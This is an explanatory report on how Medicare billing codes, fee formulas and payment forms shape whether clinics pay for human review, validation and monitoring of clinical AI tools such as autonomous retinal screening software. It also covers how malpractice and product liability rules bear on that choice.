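# How payment rules decide which forms of AI oversight last: evidence from medical billing

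## How American medical payment works, and what counts as oversight of clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that helps screen for, diagnose, treat or manage a health condition. In the United States, the hospitals and clinics that use it earn most of their income by billing insurers for services to patients. The most influential insurer is Medicare, the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare and sets its payment rules. Using an AI tool and checking it both cost a clinic money, and under those rules the clinic may recover one cost without the other.

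A primary care clinic can screen a person with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, without an eye doctor. A staff member photographs the back of each eye, and LumineticsCore, a program from Digital Diagnostics, examines the photographs. The clinic bills Medicare under code 92229. Corcoran Consulting Group's *2026 retinal imaging CPT codes and rates* gives a national rate of $46.76 for this code, compared with $30.39 when a physician reads the photographs remotely and $18.70 when remote clinical staff review them. Medicare pays the clinic, and the clinic pays the software company. Neither payment includes a separate amount for checking the program. If the clinic wants an ophthalmologist to reread one photograph in twenty, or wants to test the program on its own patients before relying on it, it has to pay for that from the $46.76 or other income.

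### Authorisation, coverage and payment

Before Medicare pays for a piece of medical software, different bodies must decide whether the company may sell it, whether Medicare covers that kind of service, and how much Medicare will pay. People often treat these as a single decision.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether an AI tool can be sold as a medical device. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent body that advises Congress, describes the routes to market in *Paying for software technologies in Medicare* (2024). Most AI tools enter as low- to moderate-risk devices. Many take the "510(k)" route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and does not have to run a clinical trial. The retinal program had no such predecessor, so it took the De Novo route.

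Medicare covers a service only if it falls into a benefit category in the Medicare statute, no exclusion applies, and it is "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosis or treatment. Medicare need not compare the service with its alternatives, and it has no explicit authority to weigh cost-effectiveness. Often no one makes a formal coverage decision, because the service fits an existing code or bundle. FDA authorisation does not guarantee coverage. The FDA had cleared reSET, an app that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy for substance use disorder, but MedPAC wrote in 2024 that Medicare generally did not cover such apps because the statute had no category for them.

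Payment requires a billing code and an amount, and both can depend on the setting. In 2024 a hospital outpatient department could collect $285 for EchoGo Heart Failure, which looks for heart failure in ultrasound images, but a doctor's office had no code to bill for it.

None of these decisions turns on how well the software performs in the particular clinic that buys it.

### Billing codes and the parts of a fee

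The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the five-digit CPT codes that clinicians use to bill for their services. CMS maintains a second set for drugs, supplies and services that CPT doesn't cover. Most new AI services start with a temporary "Category III" code, which lets the AMA and insurers gather data on use and results. A permanent Category I code requires evidence of safety and effectiveness in peer-reviewed journals. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the code set had one AI-classified code in 2021, and the panel has since accepted 43 for the years 2021 to 2028.

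Medicare's physician fee schedule attaches amounts to codes. It covered about 9,000 types of service in 2024, by the count in MedPAC's *Physician and other health professional services* (2026), and MedPAC (2025) put that year's payments at $93.8 billion, including what patients paid themselves. The health policy organisation KFF describes each fee as a weighted sum of clinician work, practice expense and malpractice insurance. CMS measures all of them in relative value units, adjusts each for local costs, and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor:

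Fee = (work units × local index + practice expense units × local index + malpractice units × local index) × conversion factor

*Fixing Medicare Physician Payments*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, explains that work units reflect a clinician's time and the intensity of the decisions. Malpractice units reflect the cost of insuring against lawsuits, and practice expense units cover nearly everything else.

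The conversion factor for most physicians in 2026 is $33.40, so the retinal fee of $46.76 corresponds to 1.40 units, none of which is for physician work. The factor drops to $32.63 for 2027, according to *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026), and the same 1.40 units would then pay $45.68. The fee would fall even if nothing about retinal screening changed. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) attributes most of the cut to the end of a one-year increase that Congress had passed. The schedule must also stay budget-neutral, so a higher payment for one service lowers the payments for others.

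Practice expense has a direct and an indirect part. Direct expense covers the staff time, disposable supplies and equipment that a particular service uses, which CMS adds up item by item. Indirect expense covers rent, administration and other costs not tied to a particular service, which CMS spreads over the whole fee schedule by formula. CMS has historically treated most software and licence fees as indirect. For example, it declined to count a $25 "per click" charge for the retinal program as a direct cost. The salary of an analyst who tracks an AI tool's error rate would presumably also be indirect, as administration, so a clinic would get no more per photograph for employing one.

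CMS also divides the fees for many diagnostic tests into a technical component, for producing the image or measurement, and a professional component, for the physician's interpretation. Different businesses can bill for each. A physician-read retinal photograph has both components, according to the Medicare contractor CGS (2023). The code for a staff review pays only the technical component, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for teleophthalmology for remote diabetic eye screening*. The code for software analysis has a higher fee than the physician's, but it also lacks a professional component, so none of the fee pays a doctor to look at the image.

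Payment also depends on where the service takes place. In an office, one fee covers all the resources. In a hospital, the practitioner's fee covers only the practitioner's share, and the hospital bills under its own payment system. This is why the payment for the same retinal analysis was $41 in an office and $58 in a hospital outpatient department in 2024.

Parts of this payment system may not last. In its *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), CMS called the AMA surveys behind many of its values unreliable and said it wanted auditable cost data for practice expense. The Endocrine Society, in its *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary*, interpreted the July proposal as a sign that CMS might move away from the AMA's codes and valuations altogether.

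### Forms of payment

The fee schedule is one way of paying among several, and each rewards something different.

| Form | What the insurer pays for | Who gains from doing more or less |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | Each visit, test or procedure | The provider gains by delivering more of anything that has a fee above its cost |
| Separate payment | An additional amount each time the provider uses a particular tool or service | The provider gains from more use if the amount exceeds the cost; so does a vendor that charges per use |
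| Bundled payment | One amount for a whole service or episode, whatever tools or checks go into it | The provider gains by spending less inside the bundle |
| Capitation | A fixed amount per patient per period | Whoever holds the payment gains when patients need, or get, less care |
| Outcome payment | Measured patient results, wholly or in part | The provider gains from better measured results, and from reaching them with less work |

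These forms overlap. Medicare pays a hospital one bundled amount for an inpatient stay, set by the patient's diagnosis group, but the hospital can receive an add-on for a new technology for two or three years, after which the bundled amount covers it. In outpatient departments, CMS decides service by service whether to pay separately for an item or "package" it into the payment for something larger. CMS has paid separately there for most of the AI software that it calls Software as a Medical Service (SaMS) in its 2027 rulemaking. In Medicare Advantage, the part of the programme that private insurers run, the government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, which is capitation. The insurer may still pay the doctor per visit, which gives the doctor the usual fee-for-service incentive. Outcome payment is rarer, although in July 2026 CMS began ACCESS, a ten-year outcome-payment programme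 for chronic care.

According to Medical Economics (2026), MedPAC found in a June 2026 report that all three of Medicare's main approaches to payment create the wrong incentives: fee-for-service, Medicare Advantage, and the alternative models that adjust payment for cost and quality.

### Why private insurers pay attention to Medicare

Private insurers negotiate their own prices and do not have to match Medicare's, but they use the same billing codes because CPT is the national coding standard. For example, Anthem's *Clinical UM Guideline* on retinal screening lists the same three codes that Medicare uses for staff review, physician reading and autonomous analysis.

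An insurer may also copy the ratio between two Medicare fees, such as those for primary and specialist care, while setting a different overall payment level, as CRFB points out. A service that Medicare values low can therefore be priced low elsewhere without anyone reassessing its value. Medicare Advantage insurers have less freedom to depart from Medicare because, with few exceptions, they must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers.

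Developers know how medical payment works when they choose what to build. Palmer (2026) writes in *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software* that Medicare's payments, and their influence on private coverage, significantly affect which clinical software reaches patients. Still, a typical hospital deals with many insurers whose rules differ, so a change in Medicare's rules affects only part of the hospital's income.

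### Four kinds of oversight

An oversight arrangement determines who checks an AI system in use, what they check, how often, and what they can do about an error. The activities called "oversight" have little in common as budget items, so it helps to separate them.

Case review means that a person checks the AI's output for an individual patient, before it takes effect or soon afterwards. In the eye clinic, an ophthalmologist does this by rereading the patient's photograph. Local validation means testing the program before the clinic relies on it. Staff run it on photographs of the clinic's own patients, taken with the clinic's camera, whose correct diagnoses they already know. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring, once the program is in use, how many photographs it fails to grade, how many patients it refers, and how many of the patients it cleared later turn out to have the disease.

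Oversight also includes the power to stop or escalate. A nurse may override a single result and send the patient to a specialist, or a medical director may switch the program off. This requires a person with the authority and time to act, and another way to screen patients while the program is off. A clinic without this power can detect errors but be unable to act on them.

The cost of case review rises with the number of patients because someone has to spend time on each photograph. Local validation costs roughly the same whether the clinic screens a hundred people or ten thousand, though a software update may mean repeating it. Monitoring has fixed costs for the data system and the analyst, plus the cost of establishing the true diagnosis for each case in the sample. The power to stop has mostly fixed costs, with a burst of spending when someone uses it.

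*Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), lists several fixed costs of this sort: new governance and infrastructure, staff retraining, and licences that an organisation pays for before it sees any return. It reports on a workshop of health-system, insurance and technology leaders, so it is decent evidence of what such leaders find expensive, but not of how much those things cost.

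Fixed oversight costs are higher per patient for small providers than for large ones. MedPAC makes the same point about software subscriptions, whose cost per patient falls as a hospital treats more patients. Suppose, for illustration, that validation and a year of monitoring cost $20,000. A clinic that photographs 400 patients a year would spend $50 per patient, which is more than the entire Medicare fee. A health system that photographs 20,000 would spend $1. But a rule requiring a second reading of every photograph would cost both about the same per patient.

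### The AMA's classes of AI

The amount of human work a billing code assumes depends partly on how the AMA classifies the software. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts software by its output and by the role of that output in care. The AMA's editorial panel revised the wording in May 2026, and the current version follows.

Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data "without deriving a parameter" (an index, score or classification) and without offering an interpretation or conclusion. By definition, the service includes work by a physician or other qualified professional, who must interpret the output and write the report.

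Augmentative software derives a parameter, such as a risk score, but does not produce an independent interpretation. The parameter must differ in kind from the input data, so a sum or average of the inputs does not qualify. The physician may or may not need to interact with the software during this process, for example by adjusting its settings. The AMA expects that existing codes will typically cover the related physician work, such as a visit at which the doctor considers the score. An augmentative code may therefore bring the doctor no additional payment for considering the output.

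Autonomous software derives parameters and interprets them "without concurrent physician or other QHP involvement" (a QHP is a qualified health care professional). The AMA divides this class into three levels according to the physician's role. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must use judgement to implement or reject the recommendation. Level II software must give a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before taking it, for instance through an alert. Level III software acts automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes.

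Level I includes case review, and Level II relies on the power to stop. Level III relies on that power plus something close to monitoring, because the new wording calls for physician "oversight and review of performance", typically over multiple interventions. The earlier text, AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, required only that a physician take the initiative to contest what the software had begun. Neither version specifies how often anyone should review performance. A level also doesn't show that the review took place, since it describes the software and not the clinic.

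Many people who write about payment use a simpler division, in which assistive AI informs a clinician who decides, and autonomous AI reaches a conclusion or acts without a clinician deciding the case. This division and the AMA's can classify the same program differently. PHTI's example of assistive AI is a program that monitors a patient's blood pressure and drafts medication changes for a clinician to approve. The same program looks more like Level I autonomous software under the AMA's wording, because it recommends a specific treatment and leaves a physician to accept or refuse it. A code with "autonomous" in its description may therefore cover a service in which a doctor decides every case.

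## How a payment rule makes an oversight step worth keeping or worth dropping

The eye clinic that screens for diabetic retinopathy receives $46.76 whether or not an ophthalmologist rereads the photograph. If it drops the rereading, it saves the ophthalmologist's time and loses no revenue. Its only financial reason to continue is that an uncaught error might cost it money later, and the patient bears most of the harm from such an error.

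### A model of case review

Suppose that an operator, meaning the hospital, clinic or company that uses the AI system, decides purely on money. It keeps a case review if

r + s·q·L ≥ c

Here c is the cost of reviewing one case, and r is the extra payment that the operator receives only if the review takes place. The chance that the review prevents a harm is q, and L is the size of that harm in dollars. The operator bears a share s of the loss, through lawsuits, unpaid follow-up care or forfeited payments. On average, a review prevents q·L of harm and saves the operator s·q·L.

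The numbers in this example are invented. A physician whose time costs $200 an hour spends two minutes on each case, so c is $6.67. One review in 2,000 prevents a harm of $20,000, so the average review prevents $10 of harm. The review is therefore worth its cost if everyone's losses are counted, but an operator that bears 10% of the loss saves only $1 per review.

| Situation | r | s | q | Return to the operator | Harm prevented | Decision at a cost of $6.67 |
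|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for review | $0 | 10% | 1/2,000 | $1 | $10 | Drop |
| Payment that requires review | $15 | 10% | 1/2,000 | $16 | $10 | Keep |
| No payment, larger share of loss | $0 | 70% | 1/2,000 | $7 | $10 | Keep |
| Payment for a useless review | $15 | 10% | 0 | $15 | $0 | Keep |

Without a payment, the operator will keep the review only if they bear at least two-thirds of the loss ($6.67 out of $10). A payment above $6.67 will keep the review in place even if it never catches anything. If someone has been paying for a review for years, its survival is therefore poor evidence that it works.

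An insurer could in principle avoid both mistakes by paying the operator for a review's benefit to other people, (1 − s)·q·L, which is $9 for the useful review and nothing for the useless one. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, cite a similar argument for subsidising home fire extinguishers, on the grounds that insured homeowners spend too little on prevention. Paying for reviews this way is difficult because the insurer needs a decent estimate of q for each kind of review.

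### Monitoring and the number of cases

Monitoring has a cost F that hardly changes with the number of cases, N. The operator keeps it if

N(r + s·q·L) ≥ F

where q is now the chance, per case, that monitoring prevents a harm. A monitoring programme that costs $60,000 a year works out at $0.60 a case for an operator with 100,000 cases and $30 a case for one with 2,000. Suppose that monitoring also prevents $10 of harm per case, that operators bear 10% of it, and that nobody pays extra for monitoring. The large operator gets back $100,000 and keeps the programme. The small one gets back $2,000 and drops it.

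If only its own cases count, the small operator is right to drop the oversight step, which costs more than the $20,000 of harm it prevents. But suppose fifty such clinics use the same software, so that a fault found at one is present at all of them. A single $60,000 oversight programme could then prevent $1 million of harm across 100,000 cases. The clinic that paid for it would still get back only $2,000, so each clinic does better to wait for another to pay.

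This is a version of the free-riding that Bengt Holmström analysed in 1982. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) explains that when members of a team divide all its income among themselves, they will generally put in too little effort, because each bears the full burden of their own work but receives only a fraction of the result. PHTI's workshop participants made a similar complaint about clinical AI as a whole, saying that returns often go to parties that did not bear the costs.

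Clinics can share some of this work. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, propose common guidelines and open-source evaluation software to reduce its cost. They also argue that evaluating a tool within a clinic's workflow has to be done locally. Part of F therefore stays with each clinic, since a test that finds a fault in one clinic's camera doesn't check the cameras at the other forty-nine.

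Hospitals and device makers would each like someone else to pay F. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has asked the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### What each form of payment changes

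Under fee-for-service, r is positive only where the billing rule requires the review for payment. It is positive for software that the AMA classes as assistive, because part of the fee depends on the physician's interpretation. It is zero for the retinal code. PHTI's participants thought Medicare could adapt its existing supervisory codes to let clinicians bill for overseeing AI recommendations, which would raise r for those reviews.

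Fee-for-service can also raise c. One clinician at the workshop objected that assistive AI adds work between visits, taking time that could go to a billable visit. If a doctor with a full schedule could earn $12 in the two minutes that a review takes, the review costs the practice $12, not $6.67. AI can also lower c by speeding up work that Medicare already pays for. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, warns that Medicare may go on paying rates based on doctors' labour for services that need much less of it. In that case, r stays the same while c falls, and the operator has a reason to perform more reviews regardless of what they catch.

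A separate payment for using an AI tool does not raise r unless the payer also requires the review. The extra money makes the ophthalmologist easier to afford, but the operator still saves c by dropping the review. The payment can help monitoring indirectly, because more use spreads F over a larger N.

Under a bundled payment, r is zero and the cost of the review comes out of a fixed amount, but a higher s can still make the review worth keeping. If software misses a bleed and the patient stays in hospital for three more days, a hospital with one fixed payment for the stay bears most of that expense, whereas under fee-for-service it might bill for the extra treatment. If $14,000 of a $20,000 loss falls inside the bundle, s is 70%, as in the table's third row, and the review is worth keeping without a separate payment. Harm that appears after the bundle ends does not raise s.

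Capitation extends the period, because an insurer or health system with a fixed payment per patient pays to treat the harm for as long as the patient stays with it. It pays nothing if the patient goes blind after changing insurers. For some errors s may even be negative, because when software wrongly recommends less care, whoever holds the fixed payment saves money by leaving the error alone. Jain and colleagues describe this risk in Medicare Advantage, where algorithms that decide on rehabilitation and other care after a hospital stay may override clinicians' judgement. They also cite a ProPublica investigation of an algorithm that its users could adjust to produce more denials, with a promised saving of $3 for every $1 spent on it.

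Under outcome payment, a provider loses income when a patient's result is bad. ACCESS pays half its fee upfront and withholds the rest until the patient's results come in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the withheld half is $200. A review that prevents a missed blood-pressure target in one patient out of 20 protects an average of $10 per patient and pays for itself. A review that prevents a serious injury in one patient out of 2,000 protects only 10 cents per patient, even if the injury would also have forfeited the $200. So outcome payment favours checks on common, measured failures, and gives providers little reason to keep checks on rare, serious ones unless liability or some other cost makes up the difference.

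### Paying for the part that someone can count

In the model so far, a review either happens or doesn't. In practice, a physician can review a case carefully or glance at it and sign, and the insurer sees the same claim either way.

At $15 per review, a careful two-minute review earns the operator $15 and avoids $1 of loss, but costs $6.67 in time, which leaves $9.33. A ten-second glance costs $0.56 and, if it catches nothing, leaves $14.44. Raising the payment to $30 doesn't help, because the operator collects the extra $15 in both cases. The payment gives the operator a reason to keep the review, but whether to do it carefully still depends on how $1 of avoided loss compares with about $6 of extra time.

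Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the general form of this problem. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the burden of working depends only on the total. Their main example is a home-building contractor. The client can measure whether the job is finished on time but not attention to detail or helpful advice. If the contract adds any bonus for timeliness, the contractor puts all their effort into finishing on time, since an hour spent on detail earns nothing extra. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even though the client can measure timeliness and even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

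A fixed wage works here because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive. Up to that amount, the contractor doesn't care how the hours are split between the tasks and is willing to follow the client's wishes. With clinical AI, signed reviews are counted but the attention given to them isn't measured. The theory therefore favours a salaried reviewer over one paid per signature, provided the employer doesn't set a quota that has the same effect.

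The paper has other remedies. An employer can measure quality as well as quantity, as manufacturers that pay by the piece tend to do. For AI review, the employer might slip cases with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. An employer can also restrict the competing activity, for example by setting aside an hour in which the physician may not see patients. Or it can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another.

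How far this applies to a hospital is uncertain, because the result about fixed wages depends on the tasks competing for the same attention. Where doing one task makes the other easier, the same theory implies paying more for the measured one. If most of the effort lies in opening the patient's record, and a careful look then takes little more, paying per review could make reviews more careful as well as more numerous. It seems more likely that a busy radiologist's tasks do compete for time, but confirming that would take evidence about the work itself.

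### Liability as the operator's share of the loss

Under bundled payment or capitation, part of s comes from the cost of treating the harm, and the rest comes largely from legal liability. Suppose one in five harmed patients wins full compensation and the operator pays half of it after insurance. Liability then contributes 10% to s. These numbers are also invented.

Insurance lowers s by design. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that fully insured people may become more careless, and that insurers can't observe every careless act. This is why policies have deductibles. A malpractice insurer that charged less to clinics with a documented review would give them a return on the review much like r. An insurer that charges every clinic the same premium gives them little financial reason to review.

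Which party bears the loss depends partly on the kind of claim. A malpractice claim depends on whether the clinician took proper care, while a product liability claim can succeed against a careful manufacturer if its product was defective. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) explains that many courts have refused to treat software as a "product", though some now do. In a case against the makers of a chatbot, a court allowed claims about design features, such as missing age checks, but dismissed claims about what the chatbot expressed. It isn't obvious whether a court would treat a wrong diagnosis as a design problem or as expression. The health-AI lawsuits in the review were mostly at an early stage, and none had produced a ruling on the merits.

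For now the loss falls mainly on providers. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that providers are liable in most states. Contracts can reinforce this. In an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

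The AMA wants to change who pays when clinical AI harms patients. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the association's liability framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, by which one party agrees to cover another's losses. In November 2026 the association went further and called for federal and state laws to shield physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA would also make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible when a tool they require causes harm, and would oblige AI companies to carry liability insurance.

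Such a law would lower s for the physician, and its effect on review would depend on who decides whether to review. A hospital that requires its doctors to use a tool would bear more of the loss, and it also controls their schedules, so it would have more reason to give them time to check. A doctor in private practice who chose the tool would have less reason to check it. Much would also depend on what "as intended" means. If the instructions tell the physician to verify each result, a physician who skips that step may lose the protection.

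Moving the loss to the vendor would encourage monitoring more than case review. A vendor can spread the cost of monitoring, F, over all its customers' cases, but it isn't on site to reread a photograph.

By contrast, an earlier bill from a Republican senator would protect AI companies that meet disclosure requirements and leave doctors liable for errors in their work, The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* reports. Many states also introduced liability bills in 2026, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).

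The inequality misses a complication because it treats s as fixed. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI flagged the problem and the radiologist disagreed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% and 78.7% of the time, more often than when the AI agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they knew the AI's error rate. The researchers also found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk.

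These are simulated cases, and real courts have set few precedents. But if real juries behave similarly, a doctor gains legal protection by reviewing a case and loses some of it by overruling the software and turning out to be wrong. The doctor would then be safest reviewing every case and rarely dissenting when the software flags something. That would lower q, since a review prevents harm only if the reviewer is willing to disagree. It could also raise costs, because a doctor who doubts an AI's warning may order another scan as a precaution.

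### What the model leaves out

Professional duty is the most obvious omission. Many physicians would read a scan properly even with r at zero and no prospect of a lawsuit, because they regard it as their job. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this when they assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus for it. But reading a scan properly takes time, and an employer that doubles a physician's caseload can leave too little of it.

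Reputation can also keep a review going. A hospital with a publicised AI failure may lose patients and staff. This could count as part of its share of the loss, though few hospitals could put a number on it. The incentive may fade for individuals as they get older. Holmström's work on careers, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences summarises it, predicts that people work hardest to impress future employers when they are young and put in less effort later.

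Organisations also keep doing things out of habit. A former executive of an accountable care organisation, a group of providers that shares responsibility for its patients' costs, said at PHTI's workshop that clinicians resisted changing how they worked even though the incentives favoured new technology. Such habits could keep a review going for years after its payment ended, or prevent a new review from starting after a payment began.

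Regulation can require a review that no operator would choose to pay for. Medicare Advantage insurers must have a physician or another professional with suitable expertise review any denial of care based on medical necessity. *Protecting Patients From AI Insurance Denials* (2026), from Rep. Barrett's office, describes a bill called the Doctors Not AI Act, which would require a licensed professional to make any such determination. A legal requirement has the same problem as a payment per signature if nobody measures how much attention the reviewer gives. The Congressional Research Service describes an ongoing lawsuit in which members of a private health plan allege that an algorithm allowed the insurer's physicians to deny claims in batches without meaningful review.

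## The case for a separate payment each time an AI tool is used

Many companies that make clinical AI want Medicare to pay an additional amount each time a provider uses their software. They argue that hospitals won't install the software without predictable revenue to pay for it, and that hospitals can't monitor software they haven't installed.

### Predictable revenue

Abramoff, Dai and Zou (2024), in *Scaling Adoption of Medical AI*, argue for a separate payment each time a tool is used, once it has been shown to be safe and effective. Even these tools need continual updates and regulatory reassessment as patients and standards of care change, and the money for that "must come from somewhere". Michael Abramoff is an ophthalmologist affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which sells the retinal screening program, so he has a stake in how such tools are paid for.

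Their cautionary example is Pear Therapeutics, which made reSET, the app for substance use disorder. Pear had regulatory authorisations, distribution partners and evidence that patients benefited, but too few insurers paid for its products and it went bankrupt in 2023. Pear's failure is decent evidence that a developer needs someone to pay, but weaker evidence for separate payment in particular, because Medicare generally did not pay for such apps in any form.

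Abramoff and colleagues see a place for both fee-for-service and payment tied to quality, but they think health systems find fee-for-service easier to forecast. One of Medicare's quality measures, for example, requires 80% of a provider's patients with diabetes to have an annual eye examination. Suppose a health system has 1,000 such patients and has examined 600. If it uses AI to screen another 150, it reaches 75% and typically earns nothing under the measure. Under fee-for-service, the same 150 examinations would bring in $7,014, at $46.76 each.

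But they also report that getting the retinal software to count towards quality measures was quicker and simpler than getting a fee for it, and that many providers now use it mainly to raise their quality scores and don't bill the fee. One Californian health centre told Abramoff that this use could be worth up to ten times as much per patient as the fee. That is a single private communication, but it suggests that a tool can survive without a separate payment where a quality programme happens to reward the test.

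The trade group AdvaMed focuses more on Medicare. In a February 2026 letter to the federal health department, it wrote that adoption depends on payment that gives providers "stability and certainty", and complained that CMS had done little in eight years of asking for comments. It wants CMS to hold the outpatient rate for new medical software steady for at least five years, and to write into regulation the exception that has kept some software out of bundled outpatient payments since 2023. The Health Tech Investment Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced in 2025, would put a similar five-year guarantee into law for services delivered through FDA-authorised AI devices.

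The strongest argument that such guarantees would help oversight is that they could pay for maintaining the software. A vendor that expects five years of revenue can afford staff to investigate complaints and correct faults, whereas a bankrupt vendor leaves its customers with a program that nobody updates. But a vendor could also spend the money on sales, and Abramoff and colleagues give no figures for how developers divide it. The AdvaMed letter that asks for stable payment also objects to broad monitoring requirements, although it suggests that the FDA could authorise some novel devices on condition that their makers meet obligations after launch.

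### How the retinal code got its price

The FDA authorised the retinal program in 2018, when it was called IDx-DR. The AMA then created code 92229 for automated analysis and reporting of retinal images at the point of care, and clinics could bill under it from January 2021. At first CMS set no national price and let the regional contractors that process Medicare claims set the payment.

CMS then had to value a service whose main input was software, but it would not count the software charge as a direct cost. For 2022 it used a "crosswalk", which gives a new service the value of an existing one that seems to need similar resources. It chose the code for modifying a contact lens, which also has no physician work. The national price was therefore not based on the cost of running the retinal program, much less of checking it. Even so, having a price seems to have mattered, as Abramoff and colleagues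 say that use turned upwards immediately after Medicare began paying nationwide.

The lack of physician work is deliberate. The FDA authorised the program to diagnose without a physician's supervision, and Abramoff and colleagues argue that this makes it well suited to areas with few specialists. They cite a randomised trial in which autonomous screening increased screening and follow-up among young people with diabetes. If Medicare required an ophthalmologist to reread every photograph, clinics in those areas would lose much of the benefit.

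Case review therefore brings in no revenue of its own. Under CPT instructions, a clinic can't bill the physician-reading code for the same photographs, so it can't use that code to recover the cost of a second reading. The clinic would receive a lower fee if it replaced the software with a remote reading by a physician.

A clinic could probably still afford to check a sample, but it would keep more of the fee by checking none. If the software costs $25 per patient, $21.76 of the $46.76 fee remains for staff, equipment and everything else. If an ophthalmologist charged $20 to reread one patient's photographs, rereading one patient in twenty would cost an average of $1 per patient.

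### The inpatient add-on

For inpatients, the separate payment is a temporary add-on to Medicare's bundled payment for the stay. For an approved new technology, Medicare adds the lesser of 65% of the technology's cost and 65% of the amount by which the stay's cost exceeds the normal payment.

In 2020 CMS approved an add-on payment for software from Viz.ai that looks for blockages of large arteries in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. CMS used a cost of $1,600 per patient and capped the add-on at 65% of that, or $1,040. Below the cap, the hospital received 65% of the amount by which the cost of a stay exceeded its normal payment, so a stay that cost $1,000 more brought an add-on of $650. If the stay cost less than the normal payment, there was no add-on.

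Viz.ai sold subscriptions, so the $1,600 was an average of subscription fees over an estimated number of patients. The hospital received the add-on for using the software on an eligible patient. It didn't have to count the strokes the software missed or show that alerts had sped up treatment there.

To get an add-on payment, a developer ordinarily has to show that its technology is new, costly and a substantial clinical improvement over existing care. CMS waived the improvement requirement for devices that the FDA had designated as breakthroughs. A growing number of these devices use AI, according to Palmer.

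CMS ended that exemption in its final rule for fiscal 2027, according to Health Policy Alternatives' *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). It still approved 16 applications for that year through the easier route, at an estimated cost of $417.7 million, so the change presumably affects later applicants. It approved another 16 through the ordinary route, at an estimated $481.5 million. These figures cover all kinds of technology, not just AI. CMS expects to spend $1.7 billion on add-ons that year, and it doesn't have to lower other payments to offset this.

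Lee Fleisher, a former chief medical officer of CMS, told Palmer that the agency's message to developers was "Show us the evidence." A developer that wants an add-on may now have to run a study it could previously have skipped. But the study can take place in other hospitals, before most buyers install the software. It won't reveal that one hospital's scanner produces images the software reads badly, or that performance has declined since an update.

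### Software as a Medical Service

CMS made the broadest attempt at a common payment method in July 2026, when it proposed its outpatient rule for 2027. The rule's SaMS category would cover software that supports clinical decisions through algorithmic analysis. CMS's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) estimates that the whole rule would affect about 3,500 hospitals.

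Medicare groups most outpatient services by clinical characteristics and cost, and pays one rate per group. According to Auble (2026), writing for the law firm Reed Smith, CMS thinks this doesn't suit software because the groups were designed for services that use material resources, while an algorithm's costs are mostly "non-material" and hardly rise with use.

CMS proposed to label 36 billing codes as SaMS. It would move 21 from ordinary groups to New Technology groups, which it uses for services without much claims history. Payments for those 21 would stay close to the 2026 rates. SaMS codes already in New Technology groups would stay there. The 36 codes have little in common clinically. Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) lists the retinal program and software that estimates fracture risk, analyses eye movements after a concussion and maps prostate cancer.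 The American College of Radiology (ACR) gives the example of a code for 3D printing services that would move from the lowest group of diagnostic tests to the third New Technology level.

Palmer reports a range of about $21 to $900 per use. Each New Technology group covers a band of costs, and Medicare pays roughly the middle of that band. The American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025) gives a 2026 rate of $950.50 for software that analyses plaque in the coronary arteries, so Palmer's $900 may be the bottom of a band rather than the amount paid.

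The proposal also included a new billing label, status indicator O1. A hospital would receive the full rate for each O1 service, even when it billed several together. CMS asked whether it should instead apply its discount for multiple procedures, under which it generally pays the full rate for the most expensive procedure and half the rate for the others. If a hospital ran two programs on the same heart scan, each with a rate of $950.50, it would receive $1,901 without the discount and $1,425.75 with it. Palmer quotes Cybil Roehrenbeck, who directs the AI Healthcare Coalition, an industry group, as saying that the coalition would "strongly oppose" a method that significantly cut payment for AI when hospitals billed it with other procedures.

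Under CMS's proposal, software that Medicare already didn't pay for separately, such as programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms, would have stayed in bundled payments. CMS considered bundling more software, but decided that this could interrupt patients' access.

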